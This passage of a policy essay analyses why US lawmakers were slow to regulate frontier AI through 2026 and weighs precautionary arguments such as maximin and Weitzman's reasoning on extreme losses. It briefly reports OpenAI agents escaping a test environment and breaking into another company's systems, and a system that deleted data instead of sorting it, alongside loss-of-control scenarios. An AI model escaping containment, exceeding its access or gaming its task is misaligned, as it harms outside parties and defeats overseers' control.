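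Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, says that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). The dates make this a little less certain, because the House had already "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, on 5 February, a week before the memo (FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026)). But White House officials had spent several weeks privately urging Fiefia to drop the bill (Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*), so the pressure may well have come before the hold. My best reading is that the White House mattered a good deal and that the bill already had trouble in the House.

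In Florida the same month, an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported passed the state Senate, but the Republican speaker of the House declined to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. New York and Illinois completed their laws in March and July 2026, after the order, and Democratic governors signed both. This roughly fits the idea that a president's objections work through his own party. His objections can stop a bill in Utah, but a Democratic governor has little to fear from them and may even gain from ignoring them.

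Trump's public statements went further than the order. In posts on 14 September 2026 he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, and named himself the "Hoax Buster" (NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message*). A day earlier he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Members of his party could oppose a patchwork of state laws, as the order does, and still vote for a federal safety law. His denial of the danger makes that vote much harder, since they would have to contradict him to cast it.

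Presidential opposition cannot explain why Congress passed no binding AI rules in 2023 and 2024. Trump did not take office until January 2025, nearly twenty months after the extinction statement. His predecessor, Joe Biden, was willing enough to regulate AI that Trump, in his order, accused him of an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### Experts on both sides

Expert disagreement is one possible explanation for the inaction in those earlier years. Specialists differ so widely over loss of control that a legislator can cite a distinguished expert to support almost any vote. The disagreement favors legislators who want to wait, because they need only show that respectable people doubt the danger, while those who want to restrict an industry have to persuade colleagues that the danger is real.

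If disagreement among experts were the main obstacle, opponents of regulation would cite the sceptical experts, and their opposition would soften as the experts came closer to agreement. Newsom's behaviour fits this explanation reasonably well. He vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of empirical analysis, convened experts, and signed a milder bill a year later.

Scientific disagreement about AI doesn't seem to explain Trump's dismissal of the warnings. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that he compared the fear of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change. He has long rejected those warnings, despite much stronger scientific agreement than exists on AI. He was also unimpressed that the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. A consensus among AI researchers would probably change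 little for politicians who reason this way.

Expert disagreement may matter most to legislators who are undecided, and it probably affects the content of a law more than whether one passes. People who disagree about extinction risk can still agree that companies should report accidents.

### Competition with harms already here

Some critics have argued that the extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as reproducing biases against minorities or spreading false information. A legislator who spends a year on superintelligence has less time for these problems.

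Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks.

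The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with. These results are evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about what ordinary people worry about, at least just after reading a few headlines.

These experiments don't settle what happens in a legislature, because a person can add a worry without giving one up, while a committee that spends more time on electricity prices has less for frontier models. Since the public cares more about immediate harms, present problems would probably crowd out extinction risk, if there is any crowding out, rather than the reverse, which the critics feared. The agenda for the next Congress fits this pattern. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*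 (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts data centers first, ahead of frontier model safety, cybersecurity and workers' welfare.

Present harms can also help a bill on remote dangers. Fiefia put child protection and frontier safety in one Utah bill, and the preemption statute Trump requested in his order would exempt child safety. A sponsor therefore has good reason to attach a remote danger to a familiar one, although the Utah bill still failed.

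### What voters wanted, and how much

By 2026 there was little doubt that Americans wanted rules for AI. In a CNBC survey of registered voters, 52% thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it, and 32% thought they should continue without a pause. But legislators can safely ignore what most people want if few of them will base their vote on it. If this explanation is right, majority support alone would not be enough, and legislators would act once the issue became a priority for voters.

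AI became a political priority in 2026 through opposition to data centers. Texas governor Greg Abbott had promised in 2025 to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers, but he still lost his seat in November (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

In the NBC News exit poll for that election, which included early voters, 23% of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% said they were a major factor, which together make the widely quoted 56%. Because the question combined AI with data centers, the poll can't separate voters angry about their electricity bills from voters afraid of human extinction. Voters were also asked how much the issue mattered, not whether it mattered more than others. The economy, petrol prices,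 corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* likewise found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, the researchers wrote in Talking Points Memo. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment. The researchers do not list extinction as a category. Some of the distrustful 13% may have had it in mind, but most people were clearly talking about other things.

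A legislator could reasonably conclude from these results that voters would reward a law on data centers. The results are much weaker evidence about whether voters would reward a law on loss of control. Still, the CNBC survey suggests that such a law would not be unpopular, so a legislator who already wants one is freer to vote for it.

### The second half of 2026 as a test

Several of the supposed obstacles to a federal statute weakened between July and November, but there was still no statute by early December. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the autumn, Anthropic circulated its own bill, although any federal law would cover the company. In November, Democrats won control of Congress in an election decided partly on the issue of AI.

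The July incident was visible, serious and widely reported, but nobody died. It is therefore evidence against the loose version of the first explanation, that any alarming event would be enough, but not against the strict version, which requires deaths. The incidents prompted some response short of a statute. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents, Infobae reported, and members of Congress introduced bills on rogue agents and shutdown powers.

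Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model, which the state laws do not, so it doesn't fit the view that the industry simply blocks regulation. But the conditions are narrow. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and the risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could end up paying the evaluators who judge the risk. Companies that expect a law anyway have a strong reason to help write it, so the concentrated-costs explanation still holds as a claim that companies influence which rules pass. The industry was also still divided. Leading the Future said after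 the election that it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

Events in the same months strengthen the case that presidential opposition matters. Trump responded to the warnings with his hoax posts and then with a voluntary accord, and the Speaker defended him. Yet no frontier AI bill reached the president's desk, so he never had to veto one. The FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsor is the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". By mid-November, five months after its introduction, it had 11 co-sponsors in the 435-member House. Members may have been anticipating a veto, or they may not have cared much about the bill, and an outside observer could not tell which.

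On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would, among other things, protect households from paying for data centers' electricity. Senators had introduced it only in September. The bill still needed amendments and a final vote, but its progress shows that many Republicans and Democrats could act together quickly on AI's effects when voters were complaining about their electricity bills. This supports the explanations based on visible harm and competition for attention, and it counts against the idea that Congress could do nothing about AI.

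The evidence of disagreement among specialists about the chance of losing control barely changed. Alexandr Wang's warning came only in November. It was notable because Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement.

None of this can settle the question, mainly because the Congress that failed to act in those weeks was elected in 2024, and the winners of November's elections do not take their seats until January 2027. Also, if several obstacles are each enough to stop a bill, removing one changes nothing, and that obstacle will wrongly look unimportant. Voters may have started to care about AI just when the president's opposition became enough to stop a law by itself.

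The next Congress should make it somewhat easier to tell the explanations apart, because Democratic majorities will face a Republican president. If a frontier bill passes both chambers and is vetoed, that would suggest the president was the obstacle. If the majorities pass laws on data centers and children but let the frontier bills lapse, visible harm and voters' priorities would look more important. If a frontier law passes only after being cut to roughly what the companies proposed, it would be reasonable to think the money mattered more.

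## How slowly laws are made and how fast AI systems improve

A bill takes time even when most legislators want it. Committees hear witnesses, two chambers have to agree on one text, and companies need notice before new duties apply. Meanwhile, AI developers release new models every few months. Some people conclude that legislatures are too slow for this technology, whoever wins elections. According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Maxwell Frost, a Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, told a roundtable in April 2026 that he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails" in place. He feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

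### Five years from proposal to enforcement in Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by their purpose, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. That approach does not suit a model that can do both jobs. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still amending the draft. The lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for these models as late as November 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

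Few of the duties in the EU's AI Act applied immediately. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Some of this delay was deliberate, to give companies time to prepare.

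The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were also due to apply from August 2026. But the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The EU therefore adopted the Omnibus, a package of amendments that moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and did not change the start dates for general-purpose models.

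The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the EU took about eight months to postpone part of the Act, compared with 39 months to agree on the Act itself. Postponement is easier to agree on because few companies object to having more time, and the approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to hurry. Colorado similarly passed a broad AI law in 2024 and, in May 2026, before the main duties had taken effect, replaced it with a version based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

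### The Great American AI Act runs out of time

Congress started later. On 4 June 2026, after months of negotiation, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They wanted to collect comments before introducing a bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

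The draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job losses as well as frontier models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsors split it up so each committee could work on its own part. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

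By 17 September none of the bills had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said that day. He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, after which the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. A group of 107 House Democrats had asked the Speaker on 16 September to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids the usual debate but fails if one senator objects. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a "kill switch" that the company would control. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that anything more ambitious "would be impossible", certainly before the midterm elections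 and probably in the weeks after them.

Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. According to *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of the month it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election.

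After the election, the old Congress keeps legislating in a lame-duck session until the new one convenes on 3 January 2027. Every bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. In late November Obernolte still hoped that the House would approve the summer's legislation in time, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan had published an outline on 19 November that changed the FRONTIER Act's most disputed clause, and that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December.

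Democrats also disagreed about how to avoid going through eight committees again. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a single select committee to handle AI. Chris Van Hollen, who was running to lead the Senate Democrats, supported the idea, while Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Van Hollen lost the leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hadn't taken a position on the proposal.

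A select committee might save time, but only if the existing committees gave up some of their power. Otherwise, a bill's sponsor would have one more committee to satisfy.

### How to measure the speed of AI

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how quickly AI agents are improving. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Longer tasks are usually harder for the models, so METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner or take longer.

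In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon therefore grew 61-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but a cut of that size would barely change the doubling time. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position on the AI Act when GPT-4 was released, and the Act's duties for such models began in the same month as GPT-5's release.

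Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. METR found about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days when it looked at models released since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires 80% success. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

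2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

A Congress lasts 24 months. A seven-month doubling time allows about 3.4 doublings (24 ÷ 7) in that period, an 11-fold increase. A four-month doubling time allows six, a 64-fold increase. The table also includes 36 months, the period for which the Great American AI Act would have blocked some state laws.

| Doubling time | Growth over one Congress (24 months) | Growth over a three-year preemption (36 months) |
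|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | about 5,000-fold |

If a model starts with a horizon of 16 hours, an 11-fold increase would bring it to about a month of full-time human work, a 64-fold increase to six months, and a 512-fold increase to four years.

These extrapolations shouldn't be taken too literally. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every four months, it would double 30 times in ten years, a billion-fold increase. A model that started with 16-hour tasks would end up handling tasks that take one person eight million years. Something would interrupt the trend before then, but nobody knows whether that would happen within one Congress.

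METR can no longer measure the trend well either. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its suite contains too few tasks of that length. To test a 64-fold increase from there, METR would need tasks that take skilled people six months, and would have to pay people to do them or at least estimate how long they would take.

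### Why a longer horizon is not the same as more danger

A time horizon measures success on mostly technical tasks whose results can be clearly scored. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that models did worse on messier tasks, which are more like ordinary work. Seizing power from unwilling people would presumably be a very messy task.

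In the same study, the horizon for 80% success was only about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50% success. A plan with ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of working, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. This is somewhat reassuring if a system gets only one attempt, because failures might alert its overseers, but much less so if someone can run thousands of copies and needs only one to succeed.

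Loss of control depends on a system's capabilities, but also on how it tends to behave and what it can access. A developer could lengthen a model's horizon while making it more obedient, and the danger might fall. A model could also become better at advising someone on how to grow a virus without any change in its horizon.

A 64-fold longer horizon doesn't mean a 64-fold higher chance of extinction, and nobody has worked out how to convert one into the other. The horizon is better evidence of how soon a law will be out of date, though that also depends on the rule. A duty to report accidents within 72 hours can remain useful however capable the models become, while a list of required tests may become obsolete in months.

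### How fixed numbers age

Compute thresholds become outdated especially quickly. When EU negotiators settled on 10<sup>25</sup> operations in December 2023, only a few models were near that figure. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it. As training budgets grow, a threshold that at first picked out the most capable models will include more and more that are good but not among the best, which tends to produce false alarms.

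Better methods cause the opposite error, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need a tenth as many after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. A developer could then train an equally capable model without exceeding Europe's threshold or California's higher one. The study's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold reduction could take anywhere from a year and a half to almost four years.

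Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because raising it removes ordinary models from the law's scope but lets more small, dangerous ones escape, and lowering it does the reverse. Legislators also copy each other's thresholds. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold as California, New York, Illinois and Utah's failed bill, so all of these texts will need changing at about the same time.

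### Three ways to keep a law current

The most direct remedy is delegated rulemaking, in which a legislature sets a law's aims and lets an agency fill in and update the details. The EU used it for the compute threshold, which the Commission can change without a new Act. Parliament or the national governments have three months to object and can extend that to six. The Great American AI Act would have given similar flexibility to the Department of Commerce and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for instance by letting them set the minimum quality of developers' safety documents.

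Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, favors a federal agency that can license auditors and define an adequate audit, and argues that state laws are weaker without such powers. California's law lets a company comply with a short, general document, and he cites xAI's framework as an example. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted" standards, but the statute gives no agency explicit authority to write them.

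Delegation works only if the agency is able and willing to use its powers. Bullock doubts that an agency can build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months, and notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary at the time, had generally been sceptical about AI safety. US courts have also become less willing to let agencies read broad powers into vague statutes.

An agency can act very quickly when it already has the power it needs. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used existing export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that Congress had not designed those powers for AI, that using them might have been unlawful, and that the company had no due process. His example is a good argument for delegating powers in advance, with a proper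 procedure, because an administration in a hurry will otherwise use whatever powers it has.

A milder remedy is to review the law every year. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annually whether the legislature should update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature can ignore the advice, so this keeps elected politicians in charge but does little to make them act faster. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency change the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation.

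A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, an obsolete rule stays in force until a majority votes to remove it. Sunset clauses are useful against false alarms, but good rules can also lapse if the legislature is slow to renew them. In 2015, for example, Congress put a ten-year limit on a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and part of the Great American AI Act would have renewed that law until 2035.

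The Act's preemption clause would have expired after three years. Until then, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, which the draft defined as what a developer does before deployment. They could still have enforced laws on how people use AI and general laws, such as those against fraud. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives an expiry date only for this clause, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal audit and disclosure duties would lapse at the same time. If so, Congress would have had to act by then or leave developers without federal safety rules.

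Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia called three years, the length of the proposed freeze on state AI laws, "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), though it sounds short by the standards of federal law. He had also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers opposing the freeze, Broadband Breakfast reported. Their strongest argument is speed. California vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another within a year, while Congress had passed none in three. The freeze would therefore stop the faster legislatures and leave any response to a new danger to Congress, or to a federal agency with enough delegated power.

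The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause so that it covered only new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn the clause into a floor, letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That would largely remove the problem of speed, but the industry would not get the single national rulebook it wanted.

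Of the three remedies, delegation seems best for numbers such as compute thresholds, which need frequent technical changes. A sunset clause is better suited to a provision that could do lasting damage if it is wrong. Preemption is arguably such a provision, but three years is a long time to wait for a correction.

### Laws passed within weeks

Legislatures can pass laws quickly. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The House passed the final bill one day after its introduction, and the Senate passed it the next day by 98 votes to 1. In 2019 New Zealand's Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms within four weeks of the mosque shootings in Christchurch. Many people already owned these guns, but only one member voted against the ban.

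Both legislatures were responding to mass killings whose cause nobody disputed. The American officials also had a head start, because the Justice Department had wanted some of the new powers for years and could reuse earlier proposals. The laws passed so quickly that members had almost no time to study what they were voting for. Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. This led to a second debate, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

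Congress can also act quickly without a disaster. Senators unveiled an energy permitting bill in September 2026, and Trump signed it into law on 3 December (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). The House took up the Senate's text without amending it. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, complained that the House was skipping the usual hearings and facing a "take it or leave it" choice (Neenan, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, 2026).

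That bill took somewhat longer than it appears, because negotiators did the slow work before the final text existed. The committee's chairman told the House that it had already held 18 hearings on permitting and heard 81 witnesses during that Congress (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026).

The claim that legislatures cannot keep up with AI is therefore too strong. Procedure takes at least days or weeks, and most of the remaining time is spent negotiating and drafting a text that people can accept. Even if none of the Great American AI Act passes in this Congress, the work on it may save time later, because legislators would have a draft to start from after an AI disaster. They could probably pass a version of it within weeks if Congress could still function and people agreed on what caused the disaster. An agency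 would still need much longer to recruit and train staff who could judge whether a frontier model was safe.

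## The case for acting before the risk is measured

Congress can pass a law within weeks of a disaster, but a law passed afterward is no use if the disaster kills everyone. This is the main reason some people want legislators to act before the risk is measured. Some of them think extinction is likely. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path in a statement quoted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Someone who believes this can justify strong measures without a special theory of uncertainty. Others claim only that nobody knows how likely it is. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

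Senator Bernie Sanders also argued from uncertainty in his December speech. He accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This is harder to defend than Scholz's position, because it asks legislators to accept real drawbacks for a benefit they can't estimate. But it is the argument that might persuade people who don't already expect a catastrophe.

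### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, whose everyday form is "better safe than sorry", holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Governments and scholars have written many versions of the principle, and some demand much more than others.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a mild version of the case for acting early. Under this principle, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures. This rules out unsettled science as an argument for doing nothing, but an official can still reject a measure because it costs too much or achieves too little. If legislators applied the principle to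 AI, it would fairly easily support inexpensive testing and reporting rules, but it would not be enough to justify a ban.

The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drafted in Wisconsin in 1998, is much stronger. It leaves out the condition that measures be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity rather than on the public. Drug regulation already works roughly like this, since a company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, similarly objects to letting AI companies rely on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

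A drug company can meet its burden of proof by testing a medicine on a few thousand volunteers. AI developers have no comparable trial for superintelligence, because the first serious failure might affect everyone. If nobody can produce the required evidence, shifting the burden of proof has the same effect as a ban. Many supporters of the strong version would accept that result and say a company shouldn't build a system it can't show is safe.

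The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version but proposed a narrower one in papers published in 2006 and 2007. He argued that regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even when they can't reliably judge its probability, and he compares the extra expense to buying insurance. But he also wants regulators to consider cost, prefer cheaper measures that work as well, and count any new dangers the measures create.

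### Maximin and when to use it

Sunstein's principle leaves open how much weight the worst case should get. The maximin rule gives it all the weight, by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so people can apply it when the probabilities are unknown.

Maximin is a terrible rule for everyday life. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he should stay in New York, no matter how safe the flight or how good the job.

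The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which maximin is reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapted three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they cannot accept.

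Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, so that nobody can justify a precaution by inventing a frightening story. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the first two conditions, because airlines have good records of how often planes crash and he cares a great deal about the better job.

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues for applying maximin to AI. When a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, he says, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome instead of waiting for better numbers. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) responds to an argument in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson points out that governments already regulate in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He considered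 California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, a small step in the right direction.

AI seems to meet Gardiner's first condition, because experts disagree about both the probabilities and how to model them. Tokson complicates this by citing a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. If legislators could rely on that figure, they would not need maximin, because an ordinary calculation of expected losses would favour strong measures. But Tokson calls the 10% a best guess, and his argument still works if legislators treat it as weak evidence that the danger isn't negligible.

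Tokson also gives reasons to think the threat is realistic. He divides the extinction scenario into three steps (AI becomes more capable than people, its goals conflict with theirs, and it wipes them out) and looks for a precedent for each. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. A system trained to quickly sort data learned to delete it instead. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Tokson thinks experts can estimate a probability for each step and multiply them. But the precedents are better evidence that the scenario is plausible than of how likely it is. The extinction precedent is also an imperfect match, because people design AI systems and can inspect them first, which the species wiped out by humans could not do with us.

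The second condition is much harder to meet. Superintelligence might cure diseases or make poor countries rich, and someone with terminal cancer would not consider a cure a small gain. Supporters of a ban reply that most useful AI could continue. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, and he expects AI to help produce medical breakthroughs even under a ban. If he is right, people would give up only the benefits that require superintelligence. Nobody knows how large those benefits are, so it is partly a value judgement whether people should care relatively little about them.

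Extinction clearly meets the third condition, since it is an outcome people cannot accept. But maximin favours caution only if the worst outcome of the cautious option is better, and this depends on whether the ban works:

| Option | If superintelligence would be safe | If superintelligence would be deadly |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | People get its benefits | Everyone dies |
| A ban that works | People miss some benefits | People survive |
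| A ban that fails | People may miss some benefits for a while | Everyone dies |

Under maximin, a ban that works is better than no ban. But any ban a legislature passes might fail, for example because a secret project or another country builds the system anyway. The worst outcome is then extinction whether or not the ban passes, so maximin doesn't favor either choice.

This is a serious gap in Tokson's argument. Probably the best reply is that a ban would at least make extinction less likely. But that reply depends on probabilities, and maximin was meant to work without them.

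### Weitzman's argument about extreme losses

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion while still using probabilities. In a 2009 paper on climate change, he argued that uncertainty about disaster can dominate an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

Analysts usually assume they can ignore very unlikely disasters, because multiplying a large loss by a tiny probability gives a small number. That works if the probabilities fall faster than the losses grow. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing $2 billion, a 1/4 chance of losing $4 billion, a 1/8 chance of losing $8 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 billion to the expected loss:

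(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total has no limit, even though the worst losses are extremely unlikely. If the probabilities were instead 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the terms would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the expected loss would be only $1 billion.

Weitzman expected the first pattern because people have so little experience of disasters. Even when losses follow a bell curve, an analyst who has seen few cases has to guess how wide the curve is and allow for it being very wide. This raises the calculated probability of extreme losses. More data would reduce the problem, but nobody has data on extinctions caused by AI. So if Weitzman's argument applies to AI, knowing less about the danger can be a reason to spend more on preventing it.

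The argument doesn't establish that society should accept any sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result holds only under special assumptions, including that people would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of total ruin. The loss from extinction is also finite, at least if each life has a finite value and only people alive today count. Weitzman accepted that a usable calculation needs some upper limit on the loss, but thought the answer would depend heavily on where analysts set it. His work gives legislators a reason to include the worst case in their calculations, but it doesn't establish how much they should spend to prevent it.

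### How likely the danger would have to be

A legislator can ask how probable extinction would have to be for a particular rule to be worth its cost, without estimating how probable it is. The cost-benefit test for seat belts compares a rule's cost with (*p* − *q*) × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the loss without the rule, *q* is the probability with it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Let *c* be the annual cost of the rule and *r* the share of the annual risk it removes. A rule with an *r* of 0.1 removes a tenth of the risk, and *q* is then 0.9*p*. In general *q* is (1 − *r*) × *p*, so *p* − *q* equals *r* × *p*, and the rule is worth having if

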